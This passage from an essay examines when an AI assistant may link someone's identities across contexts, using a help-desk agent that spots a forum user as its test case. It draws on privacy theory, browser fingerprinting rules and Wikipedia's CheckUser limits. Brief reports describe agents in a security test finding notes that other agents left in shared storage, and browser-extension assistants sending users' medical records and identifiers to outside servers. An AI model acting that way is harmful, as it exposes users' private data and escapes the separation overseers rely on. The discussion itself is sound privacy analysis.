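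A disclosed link is also very hard to take back, because the manager cannot unlearn it. If the agent wrongly declines, someone with a good reason can usually explain it, get permission and ask again. Suppose a share *s* of links would each bring a benefit *b*, and the rest would each do harm *h*. Linking by default is then worthwhile only if *sb* is greater than (1 − *s*)*h*. If the typical harm is ten times the typical benefit, more than 10 in every 11 links would have to be beneficial. When nobody asked for the link, the task doesn't need it, so *b* is usually close to zero unless the link happens to expose a danger or a fraud.

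Scale is another reason to decline. Nissenbaum argues that ten people who each see the contents of a shopper's cart on ten different occasions are not equivalent to one party that records it. An assistant with millions of users is less of a single party than its scale suggests, because its conversations are normally separate from one another. But it can still join contexts through what it learned in training, the sites and records its tools can reach, and any memory that outlasts a session. The separation between conversations can also fail. KC and colleagues describe an internal security test at OpenAI in July 2026 in which agents left notes in shared file storage, and agents working on other tasks found them.

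A technician who recognises tern_44 and gossips about it commits one indiscretion, but a model that tends to mention such matches will do so in every company that deploys it. Its developer is in effect choosing a policy for all of them.

These arguments support declining as a default, which a good enough reason or the consent of the person concerned can override.

### Are there norms for an assistant to follow?

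Few companies had AI help-desk agents until recently, so their employees have had little time to form settled expectations about what such an agent may connect. Critics had already called contextual integrity vague. *Trojan Horse*, a law article hostile to the theory, cites James Rule's argument that it is too ambiguous to give determinate results, and Neil Richards's description of it as a manipulable "theory of creepy." The article itself warns that judges who applied the theory would often side with companies that want more data. This concern also applies to assistants, because if norms depend on what people expect, a company can change the norms by changing what people are used to. After a few years of assistants that casually recognise people, recognition could itself become an entrenched practice and so be presumed acceptable under the theory.

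The theory also covers cases in which no norm exists yet. According to Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, a flow of information can conform to the norms, breach one, or fall into a *lacuna*, meaning that no norm covers it. A lacuna calls for the same evaluation as a breach. Zimmer (2018) likewise counts incomplete norms as a sign of a possible violation. The absence of a norm therefore neither permits nor prohibits linking identities, so anyone who wants assistants to decline has to argue from the consequences and values at stake.

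Pell's case depends less on new norms than it may seem to. Employers could learn an employee's diagnosis behind her back before there were AI assistants, and a colleague who recognised her on the forum and told the manager would have broken a familiar norm. People's expectations are much less clear when an assistant notices that a birdwatcher and a motorcyclist are the same person. The case for declining is weaker there, because less depends on keeping the two identities separate.

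The worry that companies will reshape expectations is harder to answer. Nissenbaum can reply that a common practice must still pass the evaluation to be legitimate. But she concedes that many practices are entrenched because powerful people favour them, and she offers only the hope that careful evaluation will expose this. The presumption protects people like Pell best while assistants still rarely link identities.

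Another objection is that the forum page is public. If anyone may read it, why shouldn't the agent? Nissenbaum's book replies that "public" does not mean "up for grabs," because it matters who receives the information and how. People in the street can see a passer-by who looks at them, but not the person watching through a camera. A court record in a courthouse file reaches fewer people than the same record online. In her 2019 article she adds that people have strong expectations about public records too, including records of whether somebody voted. (Web engineers faced a related problem with sites that covertly recognise their visitors.)

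This reply is persuasive for tern_44, whose pseudonym signals the terms on which she writes. It is less persuasive for a plumber who uses his own name on his business website and in a local newspaper's comments, because he has not tried to keep the two apart. Someone who uses one distinctive username on five sites falls in between. The argument therefore supports respecting separations that people have made, and an assistant that refused to connect any two public pages about the same person would go well beyond it.

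Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue in *Position* that research on language models applies the theory too loosely. They reviewed nine works that used it to evaluate or improve models' handling of privacy. Seven specified all five parameters, but all nine used a stand-in for norms, such as laws, survey answers or general instructions to share as little as possible, and none evaluated whether the norms were legitimate. Laws and preferences are both poor substitutes, they argue, because photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy, and a patient may dislike the duty to report a disease even though it serves public health. A model can therefore do well on such a test by following a statute or agreeing with the average survey respondent.

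The table about Pell would be open to the same criticism if the analysis stopped there. But judging the joined record on Nissenbaum's three grounds also favours declining. On interests, the manager gains nothing he asked for, while Pell risks prejudice at work. She can ask the company to adjust her job to her illness without the link, and the company can test eyesight openly if it thinks a dispatcher's eyesight affects safety. On values, the link gives the employer, already the stronger party, more power over Pell without her knowledge. Both settings would also work less well, because patients need to write candidly and employees need to be able to ask for a magnifier without explaining why.

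Shvartzshnaider and Duddu report that in their earlier study, models' answers about whether a flow of information was appropriate changed when the researchers paraphrased the question or rearranged the answer scale. This is a practical reason not to leave the evaluation entirely to the model. A simple default requires fewer of these judgements, though it will sometimes block a link that a careful person would have allowed.

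### What people expect of assistants

Direct evidence about linking is scarce. Participants in three recent studies gave their views on how assistants should handle their information, but none were asked how they would feel if someone else's assistant recognised them on another site. The findings also reflect preferences, which Shvartzshnaider and Duddu regard as only a starting point for finding norms.

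The largest of the three is *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), in which Tran, Lu and colleagues showed 300 US users of ChatGPT 30 short scenarios each. In every scenario, somebody shared the user's conversations with an outside organisation. The scenarios varied at random in who received the conversations, where the recipient was based, what it wanted them for, which conversations it got, whether the user had consented, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether anyone had removed identifying details. Participants rated how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them, giving 9,000 judgements on each scale.

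Only consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details had a detectable effect. Participants made no clear distinction between a hospital and a technology company, or between research and advertising. This fits poorly with contextual integrity, which holds that the recipient and the type of information should also matter. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to this kind of sharing whoever receives the data, or may care about differences the scenarios did not include.

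The result is suggestive for linking, however, because linking can undo two of the three safeguards that mattered. People who accept that a company may share their conversations without names are relying on nobody putting the names back. Current models often can, as Wen and Li found with redacted interviews. The participants also disliked the idea of combining sources. On average, they were unwilling to give a chatbot their search history, email or device access in return for either more personal answers or a subscription worth $200 a month. Their behaviour was less cautious than their answers, since 82 percent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive but 47 percent had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT.

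The interviews by Taheri and colleagues show why people might want an assistant to remember some things and not others. Seven of the 12 participants were glad when it carried information about their disability or body into later conversations, because they were tired of repeating it. But the assistant also brought up such information when it wasn't relevant. After one participant mentioned that caregivers helped them in the morning, it ended every answer with a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the cap on a water bottle. It also raised the same person's diet when they asked where to have dinner with a friend.

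That participant, who came closest to addressing linking, kept separate accounts for business, personal life and a hobby so that the assistant would not notice the similarities and "connect the dots." They said it was easier to teach an assistant something new than to untangle two parts of their life once it had mixed them. Five participants were more willing to let the company reuse their information if it was not tied to their identity and served a collective purpose, such as research. Two participants judged a remembered fact by whether it was relevant to the current task, and one of them also wanted the assistant to say where it got the fact and why it was raising it. Tern_44's post would fail the relevance test, since the manager wanted to know about equipment, not who used it.

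The study had 12 participants, most of them experienced with technology, so it cannot show how common these views are. It also relied on what people remembered noticing, so it would have missed any conclusions an assistant drew silently, and there may be many of those. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, which found that the system had created 96 percent of the entries without being asked by the user. For 35 percent of the users, the entries included health information.

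An assistant could ask permission before it reuses what it knows, but people may not understand what they are permitting. Tonni and Shahid (2026), in *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You*, examined rules for reusing a remembered event, such as the purchase of a desk for a temporary workspace. Before saving a rule, a user might see a preview with one request that it allows and one that it blocks. For a one-off purchase, there were six possible rules and 16 possible requests. The rule that Tonni and Shahid assumed the user intended allowed three requests and blocked 13, so there were 39 possible previews. But 12 of those 13 requests were blocked by all six rules, so in 36 of the 39 previews the blocked example gave no information about which rule the user had chosen.

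In a small pilot, 20 adults chose a rule, saw an uninformative preview of this kind and predicted what their rule would do in two new situations. Ten of them were wrong or unsure about at least one, and none of those ten said the outcomes matched what they wanted, compared with nine of the other ten. The participants were classmates and friends of the researchers, half finished in under about 41 seconds, and no comparison group saw a better preview. The rules were also about reusing one person's purchase in other tasks, not matching two accounts.

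Even so, the pilot suggests that consent to memory is weak evidence of consent to linking. If half the participants could misjudge a rule about a desk, then we can infer little from a general memory setting about whether a user would want the assistant to find her on a patients' forum. An agent should treat a link as authorised only if it has permission for that particular link.

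## The case from web browsers: rules against covert recognition

Long before AI assistants could recognise a person in two places, standards bodies and browser makers had to decide when one party may do so. They were responding to *fingerprinting*, which means recognising a browser, device or writer by a combination of traits, without a declared identifier. Their rules against covert linking are probably the most developed, and many also apply to assistants.

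### How a site recognises a browser

Suppose Joan Pell reads the multiple sclerosis forum on her home laptop and later looks through job advertisements, and both sites load a script from the same advertising company. The company would usually connect the two visits with a *cookie*, a small piece of data that it stores in her browser and that the browser sends back with later requests. Pell can find the cookie in her browser's settings and delete it, and the company then treats her as a new visitor.

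The company can fingerprint Pell's browser without storing anything on her laptop. Her browser sends some details with every request, such as its version and her operating system. *Mitigating Browser Fingerprinting in Web Specifications* (2025), a guide from the web standards body W3C, calls recognition from these details alone *passive* fingerprinting. In *active* fingerprinting, the company's script also reads the browser's window size and fonts, or has it draw a test pattern that comes out slightly differently on different graphics hardware. The company combines the results into one long string and checks it against those it already holds. If Pell clears her cookies, her screen, fonts and graphics hardware stay the same, so the string will usually match again. The company can then link her reading on a patients' forum to her job search without knowing her name.

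Eckersley's *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* (2010) reported the first large measurement of browser fingerprints. He collected eight kinds of detail from 470,161 browsers that visited a test site, and 83.6 percent of them had a fingerprint that no other browser in the sample shared. Among browsers with the Flash or Java add-ons, the figure was 94.2 percent. He estimated that the fingerprints contained at least 18.1 bits of information, so at best one in 286,777 other browsers would share a given browser's fingerprint. Fingerprints changed as people updated their software or altered their settings, and 37.4 percent of the 8,833 users who returned after more than a day had a different one. But a simple rule for matching new fingerprints to old ones was right in 99.1 percent of its guesses.

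Eckersley's visitors had mostly heard about the test from technology sites and cared more about privacy than most people, so his figures may not hold for the public. In *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?*, Berke, Bacis and colleagues (2024) cite a 2018 study of more than two million fingerprints from a French news site, where only 33.6 percent were unique, though a fingerprint is also less likely to be unique in a larger sample. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, it is unclear how far such figures apply to other devices and populations. In their own data from 8,400 US users, Berke and colleagues found that fingerprinting was a greater risk for older people and people on lower incomes.

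New browser features can add signals for recognizing users. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *What Browsers Do in the Shaders*, tested WebGPU, which lets web pages use a computer's graphics processor, and found a different signature for each of 1,095 participant records. The signatures added 7.1 bits to what the browser and operating system already revealed. The true figure could be higher, because a sample of that size cannot show more than about 10.1 bits in total. However, the signatures were less stable when people returned, and a crawl of 10,000 popular sites found none running this kind of test as a page loaded.

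Other kinds of fingerprinting are in regular use. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) cites a finding that 8 percent of the 100,000 most popular domains use "high-severity" fingerprinting. Counts like this come from automated browsers. *Beyond the Crawl* (2025) followed 30 people for ten weeks and found that automated visits missed 45 percent of the fingerprinting sites those people encountered. Advertisers appear to use the fingerprints. When researchers altered a browser's fingerprint for *The First Early Evidence of the Use of Browser Fingerprinting* (2024), advertisers' bids to reach that browser changed.

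### What the web's rules forbid

The W3C and two browser makers have published their positions on recognising people, and the documents share four rules.

Nobody should recognise people by methods that those people can neither see nor control. The W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews the design of the web, argues in *Unsanctioned Tracking* (2015) that a user can inspect, block or delete a cookie but not a browser fingerprint. The group also holds that linking data does harm even when the data identifies nobody. For example, advertisers may be able to infer a pregnancy from purchases linked only by an opaque fingerprint. WebKit's *Tracking Prevention Policy*, which covers the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, goes further and aims to prevent all covert tracking, as well as all cross-site tracking, even when it is done openly.

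Browsers should also separate the data that different sites store about a user. Firefox has kept third-party cookies in a different "jar" for each site since 2022, according to *Longitudinal Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs* (2026), and WebKit blocks such cookies altogether. W3C's *Privacy Principles* (2025) describes each of these compartments as the browser's attempt to match what its user would regard as one context. A company can violate privacy by moving data between two of its own services, because shared ownership does not necessarily make them one context.

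The rule in the same document that bears most directly on assistants is that recognising someone across contexts is appropriate only if that person can reasonably expect it and can control whether it happens. Giving the same email address or phone number in two places does not count as agreement, and it is inappropriate to look for extra identifying information to help make the match. W3C gives the example of meeting your therapist at a party, where you would expect the therapist to talk about other things and perhaps to pretend not to know you. WebKit treats signing in to several sites with the same account as implied consent to being recognised, provided that the user has to do something and can see it happening.

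Finally, browsers should reveal fewer distinguishing details. WebKit has declined to build features that would let sites read a device's battery status or ambient light, partly because of fingerprinting. Mozilla's *Firefox expands fingerprint protections* (2025) reports that new limits on details such as the number of processor cores almost halved the share of users who look unique. Mozilla introduced these limits first in private windows and a strict mode, because stronger protection can break sites such as calendars, which need the user's real time zone.

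None of these bodies expects to stop fingerprinting completely. W3C TAG (2015), reviewing a draft on the subject, conceded that resisting a determined attacker might be a "lost cause" but insisted that fingerprinting should not become "business as usual."

### Google's change of policy and the fraud exception

In December 2024, Google announced that it would no longer prohibit companies that use its advertising products from fingerprinting. The new rules applied from 16 February 2025 (Lewis Silkin, *Google adopts new stance on device fingerprinting*, 2025). Google knew the objections well. In 2019 it had written of fingerprinting, "We think this subverts user choice and is wrong," and one of the two editors of the W3C's principles works at the company.

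Stephen Almond of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, quoted that sentence back to Google in *Our response to Google's policy change on fingerprinting* (2024). He called the change irresponsible because a company that fingerprints people can identify them again immediately after they clear all their site data. He did not argue that British law bans fingerprinting outright, but said that companies using it for advertising must be open about it, obtain freely given consent and respect rights such as erasure. He considered this a high bar given how advertisers used the technique. Google, quoted in Decision Marketing's *Storm erupts over new Google advertising tracking tool*, defended the change by saying that policies have to keep pace with technology and that the update would help businesses while meeting users' expectations of privacy.

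A better defence of fingerprinting than Google's is that it helps to catch fraud. A bank that recognises a customer's usual laptop can question a login from an unfamiliar one, and W3C TAG lists greater certainty for banks among the technique's few legitimate uses. Browser makers have been wary of writing an exemption for fraud prevention into their rules. gHacks' *Mozilla publishes Anti-Tracking Policy* reports that Mozilla originally exempted techniques that made logins more secure or prevented fraudulent accounts, but the current version of Mozilla's *Security/Anti tracking policy* has no such exemption. WebKit grants no exceptions to anyone, and lists fraud prevention among the practices it may unintentionally disrupt.

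The W3C's principles take a middle position. A service that needs extra data to protect people must take technical and legal measures to ensure that nobody can use the data for anything else. Under that rule, preventing fraud justifies use of the data by a bank's security team but not by its advertisers, so it is a weak reason to change advertising rules.

Browsers still offered uneven protection in 2026. In February, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief Digital Fingerprinting* (2026) observed that fingerprinting becomes more attractive as cookie tracking becomes less viable. In June, *Longitudinal Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs* described the protections in Google's Chrome as opt-in, while Firefox, Safari and Brave had theirs on by default. How easily an advertiser can recognise Pell's laptop still depends a good deal on which browser she chose.

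### The same rules for an assistant

Each of the browser rules has a counterpart for the help-desk agent at Pell's company.

| Rule for the web | Rule for an assistant | In Pell's case |
|---|---|---|
| No recognition by means that people cannot see or control | Do not match people by style, habits or other traits that they did not offer as identification | The agent does not compare tern_44's posts with staff tickets |
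| Separate storage for each site | Use facts from one context only for tasks that belong to it | Pell's tickets play no part in the manager's research |
| Recognition only where the person expects it and can control it | Link only with permission, or through an identity that the person chose to use in both places | The agent may combine tickets that Pell filed from her phone and her laptop under one staff account, but may not add forum posts |
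| Fewer distinguishing signals | Open and repeat no more personal detail than the task needs | The summary mentions that a forum member recommends a magnifier, and omits the username and the night shifts |

The rule about expectations applies even when a match is nearly certain. Suppose tern_44's forum profile shows a private email address that also appears in Pell's staff file. Under the W3C's principles, the agent should still not link the two, because using one address twice does not show that Pell wanted one identity in both places. This answers the objection that people who leave obvious clues have only themselves to blame.

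The ban on seeking extra information stops the agent from reading more of tern_44's posts, which could reduce the risk of a wrong match. The agent may therefore be left with a suspicion that it cannot check, and it has to drop that suspicion. Passing on a hedged version would not help Pell, because the W3C counts a probable match as recognition too, and a manager who reads that tern_44 "may work in dispatch" could easily figure out who that is.

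Eckersley noticed that privacy tools few people use can make their users stand out. For example, 378 browsers in his sample identified themselves as iPhones but had Flash, which iPhones did not support. Similarly, an agent that declines to discuss who tern_44 is only when it has recognised her would reveal that it has found a match. In its guide, the W3C generally prefers browsers to give sites standard values rather than random ones, so that each user looks like many others. An assistant would similarly need to give the manager the same kind of answer whether or not it suspects anyone.

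### Assistants inside the browser

An assistant that works inside a browser can see every site its user visits with it, so storing each site's cookies separately gives no protection against it. WebKit's policy already addresses a similar problem by ruling out *privileged third parties*, meaning parties that could track users across sites without their knowledge or consent because of special access built into the browser.

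Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, audited ten popular AI assistants that run as Chrome extensions. They visited 20 sites with each one, asked it to summarise a page and answer a question about it, and intercepted the data it sent. Half the sites were private spaces, such as a health portal and an email account. Several assistants sent medical records from the health portal to their makers' servers. One, Merlin, also collected what the user typed into forms, including a Social Security number on a tax site. Merlin and another assistant, Sider, sent user and chat identifiers to Google Analytics, an outside tracking service. Vekaria and colleagues point out that such sharing lets outside companies link a user across sites, which browser makers have spent years trying to prevent.

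The researchers also tested whether the assistants carried facts about a user from one tab to another. They posed as a rich young man from southern California who liked horse riding, revealed these facts one at a time, and then opened a new tab to ask about them and to request holiday ideas. They concluded that four assistants had profiled the user on all five attributes and applied the profile in the new tab. The evidence is weak for two of them, Sider and Monica, because they also got his age and interests right and suggested riding in a control run, where the researchers had told them nothing. It is stronger for ChatGPT for Google and an extension called Copilot, which did none of this in the control run's first tab. Copilot also picked up his location and his interest in riding from pages it had summarised, and used them in a new tab. Neither ChatGPT for Google nor Copilot showed signs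 of a profile when the researchers had only browsed.

These assistants carried facts about their own user, so the audit does not show whether they would recognise a stranger. They also ran on models that are now old. Two of the designs are still useful examples. Perplexity's extension had the company's server fetch each page, so it could not read anything behind the user's login. Wiseone asked for permission on every new site.

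Even if an assistant never links anyone's identity across contexts, browsing on its user's behalf can expose that user to trackers that do. *FP-Agent* (2026) measured the fingerprints of several browsing agents. For those that ran on the user's own computer, the number of distinct fingerprints closely tracked the number of computers, which suggests that the fingerprints mostly reflect the user's machine. If Pell sent such an agent first to the patients' forum and then to a job site, an advertising company with scripts on both could probably connect the visits, just as if she had made them herself.

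### Where the comparison with browsers breaks down

A browser stands between its user and outside observers, but the help-desk agent is itself the observer, so its closest counterpart on the web is the tracking script. This affects which of the W3C's principles can protect Pell. One principle requires a browser to be loyal to its user, even over the company that made it. But the agent's user is Pell when she files a ticket and the facilities manager when he asks about office equipment, and loyalty to him does not protect her. The rule about recognition does protect her, because it depends on what the recognised person expects, regardless of who is using the software.

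Pell also has no settings to change, because nothing she does on her own laptop affects what the manager's agent concludes. On the web, the person at risk of recognition has usually chosen the browser and can switch on its protections. When an employer provides the device, the W3C holds that the software on it should not report a worker's behaviour to an administrator unless this is necessary to enforce reasonable limits, and that the worker must know about the monitoring. However, Pell wrote her posts at home, and the agent found one on the open web.

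A browser can withhold its font list from websites, but the agent has to read the forum to do its job. The same details that answer the manager's question also point to Pell. Someone could remove identifying details before the model reads the page, but Wen and Li's redacted interviews show that this may achieve little. The company could do more by keeping staff tickets out of the manager's session. Even then, a model can recognise some prolific writers from its training, and separating sessions would not prevent that.

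A browser can prevent recognition by withholding the identifying signal, but some of an assistant's restraint has to come after it has recognised someone. The W3C's therapist is therefore a better model here than the browser. The therapist cannot avoid recognising a patient at a party, but the patient cares how the therapist then behaves.

Outsiders would also find it harder to check whether an assistant follows the rules. Researchers can catch active fingerprinting because the script runs on the visitor's own computer. The W3C is especially concerned about passive fingerprinting because outsiders can't detect it this way. Using a model to match two texts resembles passive fingerprinting. Pell would find no trace of it on her laptop, and the forum's owners would see only an ordinary page visit.

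Browser makers restrict signals largely because they cannot control what trackers do with them. A developer that runs its own model has an advantage here, because it can try to change how the model behaves. This difference also weakens the case for copying WebKit's refusal to make exceptions. WebKit refuses because it often has no technical means of telling valid uses from tracking and cannot know what companies will do with the data. An assistant can read the request, ask what the link is for and judge whether the task needs it. People can lie about their reasons, but the assistant still has more information than a browser does, so a rule for assistants can allow some exceptions that WebKit rejects.

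## The case for linking when there is a good reason

Much linking is so ordinary that nobody would object to it. If Joan Pell files one ticket from her phone as "J. Pell" and another from her desk under her full name, the help desk has to realise that both are hers. An assistant does the same when it removes duplicates from an address book. Other useful links cross contexts, and sometimes a person is worse off because nobody made the link. People who start from these cases want an assistant to treat linking like any other reasoning. They think it should ask what the link is for and who is entitled to it, and decline only if the answers are bad.

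### Links that people want or need

Some people want their assistant to use information about them across contexts. Most of the disabled adults Taheri and colleagues interviewed were glad not to have to explain their bodies again in every conversation. A parent who uses the same assistant at work and at home may want it to flag that a late shift clashes with a school play, which it can do only by combining the two calendars.

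In medicine, failing to link a patient's records can injure her. Suppose a woman changes her surname and address when she marries, and her hospital ends up with two records for her, only one of which mentions her penicillin allergy. A clerk who suspects that both are hers and does nothing has let her down. A wrong merge is dangerous too, because it puts another patient's history in her file, so the clerk should check with her before merging them.

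Journalists link people to hold the powerful to account, and sometimes to defend privacy. When Barbaro and Zeller traced Thelma Arnold from her searches, they showed the public that replacing usernames with numbers had not protected AOL's users. The following year, the programmer Virgil Griffith released WikiScanner, a public database that matched Wikipedia edits made without an account to the owners of the internet addresses they came from. Anyone could look up which company's or government office's network an edit seemed to have come from, but not which employee had made it.

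A link can also show that someone is in danger. A question about drug doses is more worrying if the same user wrote last week about wanting to die. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries," short factual notes that carry such warning signs into later conversations. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, not to personalise answers. In its tests across several conversations, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent in cases of harm to others. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the notes.

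OpenAI gave no starting rates, so it is hard to tell how many dangerous conversations the change would affect. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so they could contain mistakes about a vulnerable person. Still, this is a cautious kind of linking, because the user's account already connects the conversations and the model does not have to guess who anyone is.

Connecting a banned user's accounts can be difficult. In February 2026 a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself, according to CP24's *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account after ban* (2026). OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT the previous June. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that the shooter had also used a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but the company found this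 account only after her name became public. O'Leary promised better detection.

The case shows why a company would want to recognise a returning user, but it is weak evidence that recognising this user would have prevented the attack. The letter does not describe what she did with the second account. O'Leary wrote that the first account would be enough for a referral to the police under the company's newer criteria. A lower threshold for reporting might therefore have mattered more than a better way to match accounts.

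### How AI companies connect accounts

Some misuse can be detected only by looking at many accounts together. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of more than 20 dating apps that used Claude to play invented people. Users paid to keep talking, and about three in four of the profiles they saw were AI personas. Claude wrote roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Its instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and the fraud was "not visible from inside any exchange." The operators had also varied the apps' code so that app stores would not link them. A model that judged each conversation separately would have had little chance of protecting the victims.

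The same applies to companies that secretly collect a model's answers to train their own. Anthropic attributes the largest such campaign it has measured to Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign involved nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* lists evidence that tied earlier campaigns together, including internet addresses, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

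Companies also help each other find people who move between services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that threat activity "is seldom limited to one platform." OpenAI told Anthropic about an offender who had returned to OpenAI's platform, and the tip led Anthropic to an account that was producing Kenyan political posts in batches of 50, written to look like spontaneous public opinion. Anthropic's investigators needed to know that the activity belonged to one operation, but they removed the account without learning exactly who was behind it.

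A careful investigator also says how strong each link is. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) connects two sets of accounts on the social network X, one posting about American tariffs and the other falsely claiming that ChatGPT had leaked users' data. Accounts in the second set reposted and promoted the first, and accounts from both quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. OpenAI judged that the two sets were likely part of one network. One account had also shared images used by an earlier operation, but OpenAI considered that insufficient to establish a connection.

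These are the companies' reports of their own successes, and they cannot show how often an innocent customer loses an account because of a false link. That risk is real because some of the clues are weak on their own. Anthropic mentions that two of its surveillance cases shared an exit point of a commercial VPN, but a VPN sends many customers' traffic through the same addresses, so unrelated people can share an exit point.

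The investigators also work outside the conversation, using records that ordinary users never see. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that detects activity, reviews it and works out who is responsible "where the evidence allows." The team's work is a good reason to let a responsible team link accounts, but a much weaker reason to let the help-desk agent do so while it looks up office equipment.

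### Wikipedia's rules for linking accounts

Wikipedia has long allowed a few people to link accounts under strict limits. Banned editors come back under new names, and some people use several accounts, called sockpuppets, to fake support for their own side. Volunteers with access to a tool called CheckUser can see the internet addresses an account has used and the other accounts that have edited from those addresses. In 2015 they helped uncover at least 381 accounts used in a scheme of paid promotion and extortion.

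Under Wikipedia's *Guide to filing cases*, an editor who requests a check must first give evidence that two accounts are connected and explain why the accounts' behaviour does not settle the matter. If the behaviour is obvious and disruptive, administrators can block the accounts without a check. CheckUsers also refuse requests from people who want to be checked to prove their innocence, presumably because a clean result proves little when anyone can edit from another connection.

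CheckUsers also limit what they disclose. They will not publicly connect an account to an internet address, so other editors may learn that two accounts belong to the same person without learning where that person is. The software logs each check, and a separate commission hears complaints about misuse. Wikipedia applies similar limits to the addresses behind temporary accounts, which it creates for people who edit without registering. Sifaoui (2025) reports in *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses* that a December 2025 update tightened the safeguards on disclosure without giving more people access.

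These rules have not prevented every abuse. A group of administrators on the Croatian Wikipedia installed as a CheckUser an ally who could fabricate evidence in their favour. In 2015 a British CheckUser accused the chairman of the Conservative Party of running a Wikipedia account, which the party denied. A review found the disclosure unjustified, and the accuser lost access to the tool.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has also needed to correct how its own investigators use CheckUser. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reports that after checks the Foundation did not want repeated, it promised to train its investigators and make them record their reasons properly. It will also tell the Arbitration Committee, a panel of elected editors, whenever they take more than ten actions with the tool on the English Wikipedia. But the Foundation's legal department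 still governs its use of CheckUser, so the Foundation is not bound by the policy that volunteers must follow.

An assistant could copy several of these rules. It could refuse to compare accounts until someone gives a specific reason, try less intrusive evidence first, and report only the conclusion the task needs. It could also log what it compared and why. But an entry such as "compared tern_44 with Joan Pell" would itself connect her to the forum, so the company would have to keep the logs from the facilities manager and most other staff.

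Wikipedia's limit on who can use CheckUser is much harder to copy. Wikipedia can give the tool to a few people and take it away from anyone who misuses it, but the same AI model may answer thousands of companies at once, and any of their employees can ask it a question. A CheckUser also sees no IP addresses until she decides to run a check, while the help-desk agent may recognise tern_44 just by reading the page it was sent to. And CheckUser compares accounts on Wikimedia's own sites, while an agent with web access can compare a patients' forum with a staff directory.

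Wikipedia may be moving towards a system in which software flags accounts for investigation. In August 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation's developers were planning a feature to show CheckUsers "suggested investigations," according to the site where they track their work (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2025). They had first called it a display of "suspicious accounts." The new name leaves more of the judgement to the person who runs the check, and an assistant that helps fraud investigators could work the same way.

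### Four conditions for a link

The cases in which linking seems right suggest four conditions, and someone who favours purposeful linking can accept all of them.

Someone entitled to decide must have authorised the link. Usually this is the person concerned, but a hospital may match its own records of a patient, and a website may connect accounts on its own service to enforce a ban. That authority is limited to its purpose, so Pell's employer has no say over what she writes to other patients.

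Journalism fits this condition badly. A reporter who suspects that a minister runs an anonymous account attacking his rivals will not get the minister's permission, and no office can grant it on the public's behalf. The best substitute is probably an editor who judges the public interest and is accountable for what the paper prints. This gives an assistant a reason to help with stories about people in power, but a much weaker reason to help a reporter unmask a private citizen.

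Permission alone is not enough to justify a link; the task must also require it. CheckUsers, for example, refuse to run checks on people who volunteer for them. A parent who has let an assistant read both calendars may still have no use for a summary of her medical appointments when she asks about a train.

If a finding that reveals less about the person is enough, the assistant should stop there. WikiScanner could show that a company had edited its own Wikipedia article without naming the employee responsible. Anthropic could close the Kenyan account without knowing who owned it.

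The last condition concerns who would be harmed by a wrong match. A hospital merging records has reason to take that harm seriously, because it treats the patient who would suffer. But a manager who benefits from a match may accept weak evidence if the harm from a mistake would fall on a misidentified employee. An assistant should then demand stronger evidence than he does, and the employee should have a chance to respond before anyone acts on the match. If telling her about the match would expose a secret, that is a reason not to attempt the match.

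### Three versions of Pell's case

Suppose first that Pell tells the agent she is tern_44 and asks it to collect her old posts about lighting and screens, because she has decided to request changes to her workstation. She has authorised the link, the task needs it, and the agent doesn't have to infer anything because she supplied the username. The agent should give her the posts and keep them out of her staff file and any memory that serves her colleagues. It should also warn her if the company can read the conversation. If she asks it to find all her old accounts without naming them, it should ask for the usernames, since a wrong guess would give her a stranger's medical history.

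Suppose a manager asks whether tern_44 works for the company, because he worries that a dispatcher with failing sight could cause an accident. Safety is a serious purpose, but the request does not meet the other conditions. The company has no authority over the forum, it could openly test its dispatchers' eyesight instead, and an employee whom the agent wrongly named would suffer for the mistake.

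The answer is less simple if tern_44 has posted the gate codes of a customer's warehouse. The company then has a legitimate interest in finding the leak, and an assistant that refused to discuss the matter would be little help. But the assistant can start with less intrusive steps, such as helping the company change the codes, asking the forum to remove the post, and checking the company's own records to see who opened the file. If those records point to one employee, the investigator can ask her about the codes without reading what she wrote about her health.

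If nobody asks, as in the original case, the agent has no authority or need to link the accounts, so even a defender of purposeful linking should want it to leave tern_44 alone. The two views differ only over emergencies. If tern_44 wrote that she meant to kill herself that night, an agent that declined on principle might do nothing, while one that weighed purposes would look for a way to help. Even then, it could first alert the forum's moderators, who can reach her without learning where she works.

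### Invented reasons

The main objection to all this is that a purpose is easy to invent and hard to check. A stalker can call himself a fraud investigator, and an assistant cannot verify that he is one. Ko and colleagues describe two requests that use the same data, a shop's customer purchase histories and a set of anonymous reviews. A user could invent the reason for either request in one sentence. In the first, the user asks the agent to find customers who appear in both datasets and calls this fraud detection. In the second, he names a customer whom he suspects of writing reviews to boost a product's ratings.

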